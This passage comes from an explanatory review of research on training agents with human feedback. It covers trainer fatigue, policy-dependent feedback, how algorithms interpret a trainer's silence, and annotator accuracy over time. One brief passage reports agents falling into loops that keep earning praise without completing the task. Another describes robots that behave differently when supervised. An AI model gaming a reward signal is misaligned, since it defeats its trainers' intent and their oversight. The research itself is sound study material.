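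The team suggested two reasons for the poorer learning. Deliberate errors may have given students mostly bad placements to judge, which teaches an agent little about choosing between good ones. Alternatively, students may have become frustrated and judged less carefully. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers proposed replacing every student's label with one from a fixed scoring rule and training the agents again. If the reactive agents still learned worse, the placements would be the cause.

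### Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty or its scores

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues tried to keep trainers involved by showing them information about the agent. They analyzed data from 51 people who trained Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked within seven days. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of the agent's scores in the current and past games, and the other 19 also saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement.

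The program calculated uncertainty as

uncertainty = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current state to the three most similar states for which the agent had received feedback. Feedback on one state therefore lowered the bars for similar states whether it was right or wrong.

| What the trainer saw | People | Feedback compared with control | Average lines cleared per game after training |
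|---|---|---|---|
| Game only (control) | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Game and agent's scores | 16 | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Game and agent's uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the amount of feedback. Trainers who saw the uncertainty display gave the most, but their agents cleared the fewest lines. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the score display and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty display), so chance could explain them.

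The total amount of feedback also doesn't show how often people gave it. People who saw the scores trained for 565 percent more time steps than the control group but gave only 165 percent more feedback. Judging from the group averages, they gave about 40 percent as much feedback per step as the control group. They trained longest and their agents scored highest, but they gave feedback least often, so a system that monitored only the feedback rate could wrongly flag them as disengaged.

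In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) investigated how extra feedback could have done harm. They added random praise or criticism to the control group's training records, with probability ε at each step where the trainer had given no feedback, and then trained new agents on the altered records. With ε = 0.25, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty were close to those in the group that saw the uncertainty display. After the first 400 steps, ε = 0.5 matched the uncertainty better.

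These results suggest that people sometimes pressed a key just to shrink the bar, and did so more often once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows that this behavior could explain the outcome, but not that people behaved this way. If they did, the display caused lapses among people who appeared highly engaged according to the usual measures, training time and amount of feedback.

Among people who saw the uncertainty display, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to train worse agents (r = −0.73), perhaps because they cared more about relieving the agent's apparent uncertainty. But the team tested 24 correlations between personality and training, and about one would look significant by chance at the usual threshold.

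### Fifteen minutes with Infinite Mario

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment at a science museum in Amsterdam, reported in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and analyzed data from 498. Families and groups of friends sat in the same room for up to 15 minutes, each person training an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Some saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of their companions. The researchers told some participants, with or without a leaderboard, that the agent would also learn from their facial expressions, but it learned only from their key presses.

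In all four combinations, feedback increased at first and then fell sharply. Fading attention remains a possible cause even though the session was short, because much of the decline seen in watching tasks happens that early.

The leaderboard significantly improved the agents' learning (p = 0.035), and the best trainers benefited most. It is less clear whether the leaderboard also increased the amount of feedback. The team's 2016 report stated that competition increased feedback during the first 1,000 steps, but the fuller 2020 analysis found that this increase was not significant. Competition may have improved learning by making feedback better rather than more frequent, although the experiment did not measure feedback quality directly.

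The agents' scores rose quickly, then fell in the middle of training. The researchers had noticed that once Mario could run to the end of a level, trainers began to teach it other tricks, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. To learn these, Mario had to unlearn its habit of always running right. The score no longer measured what the trainers were trying to teach, so the drop doesn't show that their feedback had become careless.

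The sample also excludes some of the least engaged people. The team discarded data from 63 participants, some of whom had rapidly alternated between praise and criticism at random. Removing them makes sense in a study of how agents learn from people who are trying to teach, but the results therefore understate how often visitors gave meaningless feedback.

The team had recorded trainers' faces in the hope that expressions could supply feedback when people got tired of pressing keys. A neural network used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the person had praised or criticized the agent. It was right 66 percent of the time for people with neither a leaderboard nor instructions about expressions, and 78 percent for people with both. All of these clips came from moments when the person was pressing a key, so the results don't show whether a trainer's face still reveals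 a judgment when they aren't pressing keys, and a bored face may not reveal one.

The Tetris and Mario experiments show that more feedback doesn't necessarily lead to better learning. Each key press gives the agent another example to learn from, but the example helps only if the trainer's judgment is correct and concerns a choice the agent hasn't yet learned to make correctly. The uncertainty display rewarded key presses whether or not they met these conditions. A designer who tries to keep trainers active by counting their key presses also risks encouraging feedback that doesn't help the agent learn.

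### Why trainers taper off

Fatigue, satisficing and policy dependence are competing explanations for the decline in feedback. Fatigue should reduce both praise and criticism, whereas trainers who satisfice should resume their feedback if they notice the agent has got worse.

If feedback is policy-dependent, trainers judge each action against what the agent currently tends to do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, express this idea with the advantage function, on which they built a learning algorithm called COACH:

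advantage of an action = Q − V

Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action. V is the average of Q over the actions available in that situation, weighted by how often the agent currently chooses each one.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one 0. If the agent chooses the good action 20 percent of the time, the expected value V is 2, so the good action has an advantage of 8 and the bad one −2. Once it chooses the good action 90 percent of the time, V is 9, and the advantages become 1 and −9. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage function would gradually stop praising the good action but would criticize the bad one more strongly. Since the skilled agent seldom makes mistakes, the trainer would give little feedback most of the time, even while watching closely.

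The same calculation shows how feedback can change sign. An unusual action worth 5 has an advantage of 3 for the clumsy agent and −4 for the skilled one, so the trainer would praise it early in training and criticize it later. Neither fatigue nor satisficing predicts this reversal.

A fourth possibility is that people stop giving feedback when it appears to have no effect, as Sophie's trainers illustrate. This can happen while the agent is still performing badly, and it might look like fatigue in a record of key presses. Making the agent respond visibly should help in this case, but rest should not.

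### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback changes sign in this way. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider to give feedback between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

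The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each kind of behavior looked like. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers had programmed all of the dog's movements, so it learned nothing.

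Each participant watched three walks. On the first two, the dog behaved as the participant had been led to expect. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the three groups' feedback on the first step of this last walk, which was the same action in the same place.

| Dog's behavior on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
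| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had previously been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The feedback was therefore policy-dependent, meaning that the same action earned different feedback depending on how the dog had behaved before.

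Fatigue cannot explain the difference, because all three groups had done much the same short task. But the experiment does not show that policy dependence causes feedback to taper off. Participants had to rate every step, so they could not stop giving feedback, and they had little time to tire during three short walks. In an hour-long session, policy dependence and fatigue could both reduce feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues mention fatigue as another possible explanation for the tapering in earlier studies.

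The results also fit the advantage function only loosely. If people had followed it exactly, they would have given about zero to the alright dog, which was behaving as it had before, and their lowest scores to the good dog, which had gotten worse. Instead, they gave the alright dog the lowest average score. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve, or for still taking a detour. Their feedback evidently depended on the dog's past behavior, but not only on the difference between the new action and the old ones.

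### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Because trainers tire while their agents improve, an experiment has to control the agent's skill independently of the trainer's feedback.

Researchers could do this by recording an agent at several stages of training and showing the recordings to new participants in different orders. One group would see the agent improve, another would see it get worse, and a third would see it perform poorly throughout. Unlike the trainers of the virtual dog, participants would be free to give no feedback. The critics in the first Tetris experiment were about as active as the teachers, so recordings need not make participants unusually passive.

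The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Agent improves | Agent stays poor | Agent gets worse | Rest, with skill unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Feedback falls | Feedback falls | Feedback falls or rises less than expected | Feedback recovers |
| Satisficing | Feedback falls once the agent is good enough | Feedback stays frequent | Feedback increases | Little change |
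| Policy dependence | Praise fades and criticism of rare mistakes sharpens | Feedback stays steady | Criticism increases until expectations adjust | Little change |

The group that watches a poor agent throughout would be especially informative. Its members have no reason to accept the agent's performance as good enough or to change their expectations, so a decline in their feedback would point to fatigue or another form of disengagement. They might also give up because the agent never improves, but telling them in advance that they are watching recordings of an agent that has stopped learning would reduce this risk.

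Researchers could distinguish satisficing from policy dependence by inserting the same mediocre action into every recording. A policy-dependent trainer would praise it after a clumsy stretch and criticize it after a skilled one, as the virtual dog's trainers did. Satisficing affects whether a trainer responds, but a satisficing trainer would have no reason to switch between praise and criticism.

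A rest break also relieves boredom, so the experiment needs another comparison, modeled on Mackworth's telephone message. Halfway through the session, some participants would rest while others continued and received a message urging them to try harder. If feedback recovered only after rest, fatigue would be the better explanation. If the message worked just as well, the participants had probably been able to judge all along but had stopped trying.

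## How a learning agent interprets missing feedback

A trainer who gives no feedback may be satisfied, bored or out of the room, and the training record looks the same in each case. The learning algorithm still needs a rule for these moments, even if the rule is to skip them, and that rule determines how the trainer's fading attention affects the agent.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) explains that programs use feedback at different points in the learning process. Some add it to the agent's reward, some treat it as the value of an action, and some use it to change the policy directly, so missing feedback has a different effect in each case.

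### Rules that skip silence

In TAMER, silence adds no training example, so the predicted scores stay as they are. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version, retrains at regular intervals on stored feedback, as *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) describes. The agent can therefore still change during a silence, but only by fitting old judgments more closely.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage function, changes the policy directly:

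Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the learning rate and f is the trainer's feedback. The policy chooses action a in situation s with probability π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) is the change in parameters that would raise this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the policy doesn't change.

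COACH also expects praise to fade. Suppose the agent can choose a good or a bad action, and chooses the good one with probability p. The average value V is then p × Q(good) + (1 − p) × Q(bad), and subtracting it from Q(good) gives

advantage of the good action = (1 − p) × (Q(good) − Q(bad))

As p approaches 1, the advantage approaches zero. With the earlier values of 10 and 0, it is 0.1 when p is 0.99. A trainer who says almost nothing about a mastered action is therefore giving feedback that fits COACH's model.

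COACH also works with several other uses of silence. Its proof of convergence requires the average feedback for an action to equal Q minus some amount that is the same for every action in that situation. A trainer can meet this condition by ignoring the best action and punishing the others in proportion to how much worse they are, or by ignoring the worst action and praising the others in proportion to how much better they are. If the trainer misses half of all actions at random, the average update is half as large but points in the same direction. Selective inattention is more dangerous, because if a trainer punishes mild faults but keeps missing a serious one, COACH will make the serious fault more likely.

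Later feedback can also apply to actions the trainer initially met with silence. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to judge each one. The program therefore applied each key press to earlier actions as well, giving older actions less weight. The weight halved in about half a second for ordinary praise and criticism, and in almost four minutes for a special strong reward.

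### How one weak reward made TAMER unlearn a behavior

MacGlashan and colleagues used the same robot to show that faint praise can undo correct behavior. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they first rewarded it for staying near the ball with many rapid key presses, which the program summed into a large score. They then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

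Suppose that, with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a score of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the agent stays and the trainer presses once, which is worth 1, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying toward 1. Once that prediction drops below 3, moving forward has the higher score. In COACH, f is positive for any praise, however weak, so the same press makes staying more likely.

With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviors the researchers taught it, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it failed to learn the two that had to be built up from simpler ones. The comparison favored COACH because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. But the unlearning follows from TAMER's update rule and could happen with any trainer whose praise grows weaker. Under TAMER, a tiring trainer who gives token praise for good behavior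 can set the agent back more than one who gives no feedback.

### Silence as a reward of zero

A program can also count silence as a reward of zero when estimating an action's value. Each silence then pulls the estimate toward zero, so the effects of both praise and criticism fade. Cobot, a chat-room agent, learned in roughly this way. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, mentions that Cobot's designers added a drift parameter to account for people's tendency to give less feedback over time.

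Treating feedback as a reward to be maximized can also lead an agent into loops of behavior that keep earning praise without completing the task. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this happened.

### Silence as evidence about the trainer's strategy

Dog trainers often reward good behavior with treats and ignore the rest, so a withheld treat tells the dog something. In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this idea into an algorithm called SABL. It describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The chances of silence are then

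P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The ratio between μ⁺ and μ⁻ determines how far silence should shift the odds that the action was right. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 and silence is uninformative. Silence counts against the action if the trainer mainly rewards, and in its favor if the trainer mainly punishes.

SABL needs these numbers in advance, and wrong ones can be worse than none. If a designer assumes that a trainer mainly punishes when in fact the trainer mainly rewards, the program will count every ignored mistake as a success. A variant called I-SABL estimates the strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has revealed the right action in some situations, I-SABL can compare how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions there, and apply the result elsewhere. In each situation it chooses the action with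 the highest value of

A × (praise − criticism) + B × silences

where each term counts events for that action. The program calculates the weights A and B from the whole training history. B is positive if this trainer tends to be silent after right actions and negative if the trainer tends to be silent after wrong ones.

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms online by asking people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats, which appeared every two seconds from one of 12 points. In the first study, SABL learned a completely correct policy in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 percent for a program that skipped silences, like TAMER, and 19 percent for one that counted them as zero. The team had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ equal, which made SABL ignore silence too, so its advantage came from treating feedback as evidence of right and wrong instead of as a number to maximize. The second study tested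 the value of interpreting silence. I-SABL, which does this, succeeded in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL.

The meaning of silence varied between groups of trainers. In 125 of the 227 sessions in these two studies, trainers mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones. In only 6 sessions, they mostly punished wrong actions and ignored right ones. Many of these volunteers came from dog-training forums. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those workers responded to most right and most wrong actions in 446 of 519 sessions, and mainly gave rewards in only 59.

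These counts are weak evidence about disengaged trainers because Loftin and colleagues included a session only if the trainer pressed a button to end it. This excluded anyone who left without pressing it. In the first study, 55 of the 126 participants never completed a session.

### Policy shaping

Griffith and colleagues describe a trainer with two numbers. The likelihood L is the probability that the trainer responds to an action, and the consistency C is the probability that a response is correct. Their algorithm, Advise, counts how many more times the trainer has called an action right than wrong. If this difference is Δ, the probability that the action is right, judged on its own labels, is

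C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula does not include L, which the researchers used only to control how often a simulated trainer responded, so Advise learns nothing from silence. But the agent also learns from the game's score, and it continues to improve this way while the trainer is silent. It multiplies the probabilities derived from the trainer's labels by those derived from its own experience.

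Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared a trainer who responded to 10 percent of actions and was always correct with one who responded to every action but was correct only 55 percent of the time. Their results table lists these two settings inconsistently, but on the reading their text supports, the rare correct feedback improved learning in both games, while the frequent unreliable feedback made almost no difference. They argue that, given enough time, the agent will receive enough information from any trainer who sometimes gives feedback (L above zero) and whose feedback is not correct exactly half the time (C different from 0.5), but this argument doesn't cover a trainer who stops giving feedback for good.

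In later experiments with people, L became a target response rate. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found that one run of the small Pac-Man game took about an hour and a half. To reduce the demand on participants' attention, they set L at 1 percent and displayed the share of steps on which the person had given input so far. The resulting response rate shows how well people followed the target but is little evidence of how closely they were watching.

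The following table applies each rule to one correct action, which the trainer praises three times and then meets with silence nine times. Each praise is worth 1, the zero-reward program averages its rewards, ε is 0.2 and C is 0.8. The table covers two cases for SABL. In the first, the trainer is silent after 90 percent of one kind of action and 10 percent of the other. In the second, the trainer is silent equally often after both.

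| Rule | After three praises | After nine silences |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Predicted score near 1 | Near 1 |
| COACH | Action more likely than before | No further change |
| Zero reward | Value of 1 | Value of 0.25 |
| SABL, trainer mainly rewards | 64 to 1 that the action is right | About 190 to 1 that it is wrong |
| SABL, silence uninformative | 64 to 1 that it is right | 64 to 1 that it is right |
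| SABL, trainer mainly punishes | 64 to 1 that it is right | About 780,000 to 1 that it is right |
| Policy shaping | 98 percent likely to be right | 98 percent |

Under the zero-reward rule, a trainer who stops giving feedback once the agent's behavior is good enough can undo that behavior. Each silence counts as zero and lowers the value of the good action. If the trainer once praised a different action by mistake and the agent never repeated it, that action still has a value of 1, so the agent will switch to it. SABL changes its conclusion faster. If it assumes the trainer mainly rewards, four silences are enough to cancel three praises.

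Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested different ways of interpreting silence in feedback from real people. They asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded Pac-Man moves, with a pause after each move. The volunteers were silent 30 percent of the time on average. Agents learned best when the program counted silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

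These results don't establish that people mean approval by silence. The recorded moves were better than random, and the researchers found that calling every move good worked better than calling every move bad. If most moves are good, counting silence as approval will often be right, whatever the trainer was thinking.

### What a long silence is worth

None of these rules allows for the possibility that the trainer has stopped watching. A short calculation shows how much difference this makes.

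Suppose an attentive trainer is silent after 80 percent of good acts and 10 percent of bad ones. In SABL's notation, μ⁺ is 0.8, μ⁻ is 0.1 and ε is zero. If an act was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the odds after one silence are 8 to 1 that it was good.

Now suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the trainer has disengaged and will not respond to anything:

P(silence | good) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94

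P(silence | bad) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

The odds fall to 0.94 / 0.73, or 1.29 to 1. If the agent then repeats the same act until the trainer has been silent ten times, and any disengagement lasts throughout, the chances become

P(ten silences | good) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.732

P(ten silences | bad) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.700

After ten silences the odds are only 1.05 to 1, so the evidence is weaker than it was after one. An attentive trainer would probably have praised a good act at least once in ten attempts, and would almost certainly have criticized a bad one. The most likely explanation is that nobody is watching, so a long silence is better evidence about the trainer than about the behavior. The probability of disengagement rises from 70 percent to 84 percent after one silence and 98 percent after ten.

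The result depends heavily on how long disengagement lasts:

| Assumption | Odds after one silence | Odds after ten silences |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer is certainly attentive | 8 to 1 | About a billion to 1 |
| 70 percent chance of inattention, independent for each act | 1.29 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| 70 percent chance of disengagement throughout | 1.29 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

SABL makes the first assumption, so after the trainer left, it would become almost certain that the act was good. I-SABL could partly adapt by raising its estimates of both μ⁺ and μ⁻. But it assumes that each trainer keeps the same strategy for the whole session, so it would average the attentive part with the silent part.

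A single key press from the trainer during the ten acts would rule out disengagement throughout, and each silence would again multiply the odds by 8. Feedback on one act therefore helps the agent interpret silence about another.

An agent that allows for disengagement is also less likely to abandon good behavior when a trainer who mainly rewards is silent. Suppose such a trainer, when engaged, is silent after 10 percent of good acts and 90 percent of bad ones. If an act was equally likely to be good or bad, one silence makes the odds 9 to 1 that it was bad. If there is a 70 percent chance that the trainer has disengaged and would be silent either way, the odds fall to about 1.33 to 1.

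### Feedback that drops out or stops

Arakawa and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the agent something else to learn from. Their algorithm, DQN-TAMER, keeps two separate estimates for each action. H predicts the trainer's feedback, as in Deep TAMER, and Q predicts future reward from the task itself. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × Q + w₂ × H

Both weights start at 1, and w₂ shrinks by 0.01 percent at every step. The agent therefore relies on the trainer early in training and on the task reward later.

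The researchers tested DQN-TAMER with simulated trainers in two small grid games, a maze and a taxi task. The trainers approved of moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and disapproved of the rest, sometimes after a delay of one or two steps. When the researchers randomly dropped more of the feedback in the maze, all the algorithms that used feedback learned more slowly, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. In other runs, feedback stopped after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward.

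*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports a similar result for a different method. When the program learned from feedback alone, it was reliable only if the trainer responded to at least 70 percent of actions. When it also received a task reward, it worked at any response rate. The less feedback it received, the more it behaved as if it were learning from the reward alone.

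This solution requires a task reward that someone can program, and people often train agents by hand because they can't write one. DQN-TAMER also reduces the trainer's influence on a fixed schedule, whether or not the trainer is still paying attention. The simulated trainers judged as accurately in their last episode as in their first and then left abruptly, whereas a real person's feedback may get worse before it stops.

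### Agents that act differently when nobody is watching

Another approach changes what the agent does while its trainer is away. A robot learning to put away dishes might try a new method when someone can stop it and use a familiar one when it is alone. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) introduces an algorithm, AMPS, that works this way.

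AMPS keeps two lists for each situation: actions the trainer has seen, and actions that have received more praise than criticism. While the trainer is watching, the robot chooses with equal probability between an action the trainer hasn't seen and an approved one. While the trainer is away, it chooses only approved actions. If the relevant list is empty, it follows ordinary policy shaping. If the trainer watches an action and gives no feedback, the action joins the first list but not the second, so the robot becomes less likely to explore it but doesn't treat it as safe.

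In a simulated task, a robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. When the trainer watched for only 20 of 100 episodes, AMPS earned 44 percent more total reward than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26 percent when the trainer watched half the time and to 6 percent when the trainer watched throughout.

The experiment with a real robot was less conclusive. Ten people each supervised one of the two algorithms for 14 episodes and sat behind a curtain for another six. Total reward over these 20 episodes hardly differed between the algorithms (p = 0.79). The researchers then continued the training in simulation, where AMPS did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

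In AMPS, the person decides when to watch and may miss the moments when feedback would help most. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) therefore had the robot ask for attention. The robot asks when no action in its current situation has received more praise than criticism, as long as it has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. In a simulated sorting task, it needed attention for about 19 actions on average. A version of AMPS that received attention at regular intervals needed it for about 185 and still earned less reward.

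Twelve people then supervised a real robot while copying lists of words by hand. With the new algorithm, they copied 77.5 percent more and gave 48.5 percent less feedback than with AMPS. The researchers found no loss in the robot's performance, but the robot took only 12 actions with each algorithm, so a loss would have been hard to detect.

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* describes a related approach in which the teacher and the learner jointly identify when advice would be useful, so that the teacher does not have to watch constantly.

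Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that earlier methods treated an absent trainer and a silent, watching one in the same way. Their own algorithms distinguish the two, but only because they don't have to infer from silence whether the trainer is watching. The experimenters scheduled the periods of attention for AMPS, and the later algorithm assumes that a person who has been asked for attention will give it.

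### What followed

Most of this work dates from 2009 to 2019 and used small games or slow robots. Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz continued it in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021), which adds an algorithm that estimates which actions have received incorrect feedback. Feedback for language models, meanwhile, came to consist largely of comparisons between responses, which inattentive trainers label carelessly rather than leave unlabeled.

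Other researchers have studied reactions that people don't intend as feedback. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a system that learns to predict rewards from the faces of people watching an agent. As a first check, the researchers watched the faces and tried to rank events by how rewarding they were, without being told what the events were. They had moderate success. A system like this could learn from someone who never presses a key, as long as they are still watching and reacting.

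*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) applies the idea to conversation. A language model reviews its past exchanges with users and classifies each user reply as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. Its instructions list moving on to the next stage as a common form of positive feedback, but also advise it to lean toward negative if a reply sounds neutral. Moving on is ambiguous in the same way as a trainer's silence, because a user may do it after checking the answer or without reading it.

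## Whether paid annotators get worse over time

Many of the judgments used to train AI systems come from paid annotators, who label one item after another, often for weeks. Since they usually have to answer every item, any decline should show up in the quality of their labels.

The best evidence that paid annotators' work stays accurate over time comes from Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016). *A Glimpse Far into the Future* analyzed about nine million annotations by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for Visual Genome, a large collection of labeled images.

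### Steady accuracy over weeks and months

Some workers described parts of an image in short phrases, others wrote questions and answers about images, and others voted on whether those questions and answers were correct. The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which took five to seven hours. They counted an annotation as correct if it matched the majority vote of other workers.

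| Task | All workers | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Their accuracy at the start | Their accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The team had expected large declines. Individual workers' accuracy changed by only about 3 percentage points on average, up or down, so the steady overall average was not the result of large gains and losses cancelling out. The busiest 1 percent of those describing images each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

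Workers' early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with a mean error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone performed at the group average.

A worker can stay accurate with little effort by writing true phrases that would fit almost any picture. Hata and colleagues therefore measured the share of word pairs in a worker's consecutive tasks that were distinct. It fell from 82.4 to 78.4 percent for image descriptions and from 60.7 to 54.0 percent for questions. The average loss was small, less than one phrase or question per task. But a few workers came to rely on stock phrases, and the team classed about 7 percent of the workers describing images and 2 percent of those writing questions as satisficing.

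Workers who checked questions and answers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to less than 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. Practice can explain this, so an annotator who speeds up isn't necessarily getting careless.

### Workers who left instead of trying harder

Workers might have stayed consistent because they were aiming for the lowest quality that the employer would accept. To test this, Hata and colleagues asked 1,134 people to judge whether short descriptions matched images. Each task contained 58 judgments, including three attention checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 checks that they answered correctly, and the researchers generally rejected work if the rating fell below a threshold.

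The researchers randomly assigned workers a threshold of 70 or 96 percent, and showed some of them their rating. Average ratings in all four groups were between 93.3 and 95.2 percent, and neither the threshold nor seeing the rating had a significant effect. Workers who could have missed 8 of every 30 checks without penalty typically missed about two.

The threshold did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96 percent threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Almost everyone in the corresponding 70 percent group kept working even after falling below the threshold.

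The attention checks were deliberately easy. One paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such checks can catch people who aren't looking at the pictures, but someone who still looks and has become less careful about borderline cases would pass.

### Who stays, and who measures

When annotators select themselves out of the work, the people who remain differ from those who started, and this can hide a decline in the average accuracy of everyone still working. Suppose half of a group answers 97 percent of items correctly and the other half 90 percent. If the less accurate half quits and everyone else gets 2 percentage points worse, the group's accuracy still rises from 93.5 to 95 percent.

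Hata and colleagues avoided this error by comparing the same people's early and late work. But their results describe only those who chose to stay for 100 tasks. These workers were about a quarter of the people who described images and fewer than 5 percent of those who checked answers, so the results leave out anyone who tired of the work after an hour. This omission matters less to someone buying labels than to someone studying people, because the long-term workers produced 94.5 percent of the image descriptions and about two-thirds of the checks.

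Many people leave crowdsourced tasks early. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), on average, 31 percent of workers completed a task on judging misinformation, 50 percent abandoned it, and 19 percent failed its quality checks. Workers can also pause. A participant interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) would "just keep going" on other tasks, but left the computer about every 30 minutes when labeling hate speech. The observers in laboratory vigilance experiments could do neither, which may be one reason their performance declined and these workers' did not.

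Hata and colleagues' measure of time further limits their result. They expressed each task's position as a percentage of the worker's whole stay, from first task to last. Suppose a worker's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent during each evening and recovers overnight. Over 20 evenings, each tenth of the worker's stay contains two full evenings and averages 90 percent, so the worker appears steady. The study is therefore good evidence against a decline that accumulates over weeks, but it provides little evidence about changes within a sitting.

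Judging workers against other workers is a smaller concern. For the checking task, the worker was presumably one of the three people whose votes decided the majority. Three people guessing at random between yes and no would each agree with their own majority 75 percent of the time, so 88 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the majority vote seems to be a sound standard. The researchers' own judgments matched it on 98.2 percent of 1,000 sampled items, and when new workers voted on 15,000 items six months later, 99.3 percent of the decisions were the same.

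### Hours of continuous work

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) measured time within a sitting. Annotators on a professional platform chose their own hours and spent about a second on each question about objects in street scenes, such as whether an object was a human or a statue. The researchers treated work as continuous until an annotator spent more than 10 minutes on one item, and recorded how often responses differed from the majority.

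In the larger of their two datasets, 94 annotators gave more than a million responses over six days. After adjusting for the annotator, the image, the question and the day, the researchers estimated that

odds of disagreement after t hours = starting odds × 0.542^t × 1.212^(t²)

The first factor lowers the odds of disagreeing with the majority as time passes, and the second raises them, slowly at first and then faster. With both factors, the odds fall until about 1.6 hours and return to their starting level at about 3.2 hours. An annotator who disagreed with the majority on 5 percent of items at the start would disagree on about 3 percent after 1.6 hours and about 9 percent after four hours.

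Liao and colleagues attribute the later rise to fatigue. The early improvement looks like warming up, and it is large enough that someone who tested annotators only during their first hour would conclude that they improve with time. The exact turning point is less reliable, because a formula of this shape always turns upward eventually. The fitted curve could show a late rise even if annotators improved quickly and then leveled off.

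The second dataset contained about 176,000 responses from 18 annotators, who answered a single question over two days. Here too, disagreement seemed to rise late in a stretch of work, but the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between annotators. The people who worked the longest stretches were probably less reliable from the start, so self-selection can create the appearance of fatigue as well as hide it.

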